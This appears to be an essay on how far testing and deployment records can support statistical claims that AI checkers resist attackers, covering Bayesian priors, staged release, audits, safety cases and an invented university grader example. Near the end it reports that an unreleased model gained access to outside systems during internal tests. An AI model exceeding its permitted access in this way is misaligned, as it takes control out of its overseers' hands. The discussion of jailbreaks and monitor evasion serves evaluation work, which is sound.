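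AI checkers are often easier to test than flight software because they can work much faster in a test than in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system at ten inputs per second would take only 16 days if the system received one input a month in service. A thousand copies of a proof grader that takes ten seconds per proof could mark 92,097 proofs in about 15 minutes. Obtaining that many independent proofs, all known to be flawed, would be much harder. Littlewood and Strigini similarly noticed that as computers became faster, the main doubt about testing conventional software moved from the length of the test to whether the test equipment and the "oracle" that judged the results were trustworthy.

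### Conservative priors and staged release

The even chance in Littlewood and Strigini's formula depends on a prior that few people could defend in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges. The method then computes the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those probabilities would give.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how many more failure-free uses this caution requires. They consider software that must have a probability of about 99% of handling its next 46 uses without a failure. A uniform prior requires 4,602 previous uses without a failure. They then keep only the probabilities that prior gives to failure rates below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior that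 fits those three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free uses.

Under this approach, a single failure can put the 99% target permanently out of reach. This would happen if the boundary between the middle and top ranges were above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of at 10⁻⁴, because the worst-case prior could still keep the failure rate at that boundary however many successes followed. When no failures have occurred, a belief that the software might be perfect helps a lot, because each further success makes perfection more probable. Such a belief can be reasonable for a short program that somebody has proved correct, but it is hard to justify for a language model that grades essays.

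*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a growing run of successful tests can eventually undermine a conservative claim when the other evidence is weak and test results may depend on one another. One possible reason is that a very long run of successes suggests the tests are repeating one another.

Staged release partly addresses the limits of testing before deployment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a new type of aircraft may have made about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the whole fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. No test could justify confidence over the fleet's lifetime, but the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next stage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing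 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", which ties each stage to a conservative bound over a limited period.

Deploying in stages limits the damage from a failure more than it reduces the chance of one. Under the uniform prior, a developer who wants a 99% chance of no failure in each stage must keep that stage to about 1% of the existing record. Doubling the record then takes about 70 stages, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the same chance for a single stage that doubles the record. Small stages help because the developer can stop after the first failure, provided someone notices it.

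### What an opponent changes

All of these methods treat failures as accidents. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) examined how far they could work when somebody is trying to cause the failures.

They suggest measuring effort instead of time, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort may include hours, money, skill and preparation on another system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the natural measure of security is the probability that E exceeds a given amount e. To estimate the chance of a breach within a year, an owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend in that year, which is often harder to determine.

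Risk can also rise while the record stays clean. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tries passwords at random without repeating any. If there are 100 possible passwords, the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. After 90 failures, the next attempt has a 10% chance. An owner who saw only 90 clean results and started from a uniform prior would estimate that chance at about 1%. The list of failed attempts is valuable to the attacker, who could even sell it.

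Attackers also abandon methods that seem exhausted and invent ones that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start. Reliability engineers usually rely on a stable operational profile, meaning fixed probabilities for the different inputs, but Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security would never have one.

They still thought probability could express the uncertainty here, since an owner may be as surprised by an attacker's invention as by an accident nobody foresaw. But they recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, where researchers could observe enough breaches to learn how effort relates to success.

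Staged release still limits the harm from an AI checker's failures, but developers may learn little from the early stages about later ones. They often begin with trusted customers, few of whom have any reason to attack the checker, so a clean record with them is poor evidence of how it will perform in the first week of public access.

### Records from deployment

Unlike any test, records from a live system include some attacks from real attackers, so evaluators don't have to guess what attackers tried in the past.

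The most direct method is to audit a random sample of accepted items. Suppose a checker accepts a million items, including 50 successful attacks. A random audit of 3,000 acceptances has only a 14% chance of including any of them. Auditors are more likely to find attacks if they focus on suspicious accounts, but the share of false acceptances in that sample would not be a valid estimate of the overall rate.

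Incident reports can draw on every item, but they include only the failures that somebody notices. If people notice each successful attack with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, a year without reports is compatible with up to 28 successes at the 95% level. If the probability is 1%, the limit rises to 298. An attacker who has a working method will try to keep it unnoticed, so the most serious attacks may be the least likely to be reported.

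Littlewood and colleagues suggest measuring this bias by comparing the owner's view with that of an observer who knows about every breach. During a test, the testers can act as this observer because they know which attacks succeeded. If the owner's monitoring detects only a quarter of those attacks, the owner should assume that it misses many real ones too.

Bounties give people a reason to report a flaw, but an attacker who can earn more by using it will keep quiet. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. Prices give some indication of what attackers know, although they reflect demand as well as the difficulty of jailbreaking.

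Changes to the system make old records less useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's experience in one setting contributes to confidence in another. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the conservative confidence that the car meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and further experience there adds very little. Even this gain assumes that the new setting is probably no more dangerous than the old one. For a checker with a growing number of attackers, the new setting is usually more dangerous.

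### What developers publish and what guidance asks for

Outsiders can seldom check these calculations, because developers rarely publish the inputs. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models, including system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. Only one result in the nine came with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact denominator. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the test items depended on one another. The review was preliminary and included the 2023 model card for Claude 2, so it doesn't show how the latest cards compare with older ones.

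Better reporting could sometimes strengthen a developer's claim. By Kaur's calculation, if the unacceptable rate for a kind of harm is 1%, 520 clean results justify a tenfold reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe, which is more than developers claim in current system cards. If the rate of concern is 0.01%, the same results justify only an upper bound far above that rate. Under Kaur's reporting template, developers would report the trial unit, the counts, the correlation between items, the values of L and O, and the search's success rates on acceptable and unacceptable models. For very rare harms, they would also admit when no feasible set of prompts could settle the question.

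Guidance from the UK government covers more of the premises but leaves the numbers to developers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps: state the requirements and the attackers they cover, list the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is enough. Reassessment matters because new jailbreaks can undermine a conclusion that was right at release. GovAI's later report on biological misuse says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It calls for shared benchmarks, rates of wrongful refusal, and updates when new findings emerge.

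Published safety cases don't always make clear what decision they support. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its models couldn't scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it as research. The difference matters because a research example can leave gaps in the evidence that would be unacceptable in the basis for a release.

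Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. "Sufficiently minimized" serves as τ here, but it has no numerical value that an outsider could compare with a test result.

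Legal rules add a second set of definitions. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The framework notes that the company's own rules may define catastrophic risk differently and don't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. Anyone who claims that a model's risk is acceptable therefore has to specify which framework they are using.

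The rules can go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its safety framework was outdated and began to rewrite it. The company also paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during internal tests. The following month, OpenAI backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Independent auditors could check the counts and the choice of attackers, which a developer has an interest in presenting favourably.

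### Refutation and scoped claims

Some researchers doubt that limited adversarial testing can establish security. Nasr and colleagues apply the standard of conventional computer security, under which a defence is robust only if the strongest attackers can't reliably defeat it, even with large computing budgets. They don't artificially limit the attacker's computation, and they wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. Under this standard, one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can prove.

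Others accept a narrower claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state exactly what it covers. Homework software, for example, doesn't need to withstand attacks by an intelligence agency. If it had to, nobody could release it, even though its failures would do little harm and teachers could correct them.

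A version of this disagreement appears in the older debate. Littlewood and Strigini describe experts who think failure probabilities for critical software invite self-delusion and who would rather demand better engineering. Others argue that software should be certified without any number because a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ is impossible to prove. Littlewood and Strigini reply to both that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone expresses it as a probability. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they want that stated plainly in the argument, so that people can decide openly whether to accept the risk.

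The sceptics are right that no amount of testing can support a claim that covers all attackers. A narrower claim can be true and useful, but its limits have to hold in practice. Limits on attackers' skill are especially weak, because novices can copy the jailbreaks that experts publish. Limits on how long the claim applies are easier to enforce, because a developer can withdraw or retest the checker on a fixed date.

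### A claim with limits

Suppose a university wants to use an AI grader for undergraduate proofs. The details below are invented, but a real claim would need the same entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of the students who deliberately try, at most 5.4% will get a flawed proof accepted |
| System | Grader version 3.1, with the same prompt and pass mark as in the test |
| Threat model | Enrolled students who see only the verdicts and may use any public AI model |
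| Budget | 20 hours and 50 submissions per student |
| Evidence | 60 testers worked separately with the same budget and tools, and none succeeded; 17 of 20 similar testers broke an older version with a known flaw |
| Bound | 4.9% at 95% confidence, raised to 5.4% because reviewers recognise only 90% of false acceptances |
| Assumptions | The testers are as skilled and motivated as the students; any remaining flaw is no harder to find than the known one; students don't share successful tricks |
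| Tolerable risk | If 40 students try, the bound allows about two successes on average; the university accepts an average of up to three, because a later oral exam would catch most of them |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the grader changes, a stronger public model appears or anyone finds a false acceptance |

The least secure assumption is that students don't share tricks. If 5.4% of attackers can succeed, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 40 students will. If that student tells the others, all 40 may get flawed proofs accepted. Hiring 600 testers instead of 60 would lower the bound to about 0.55% if they all failed, but there could still be a 20% chance that at least one student succeeds. The university would probably gain more from auditing accepted proofs every week, so that it could withdraw the grader before a trick spread.
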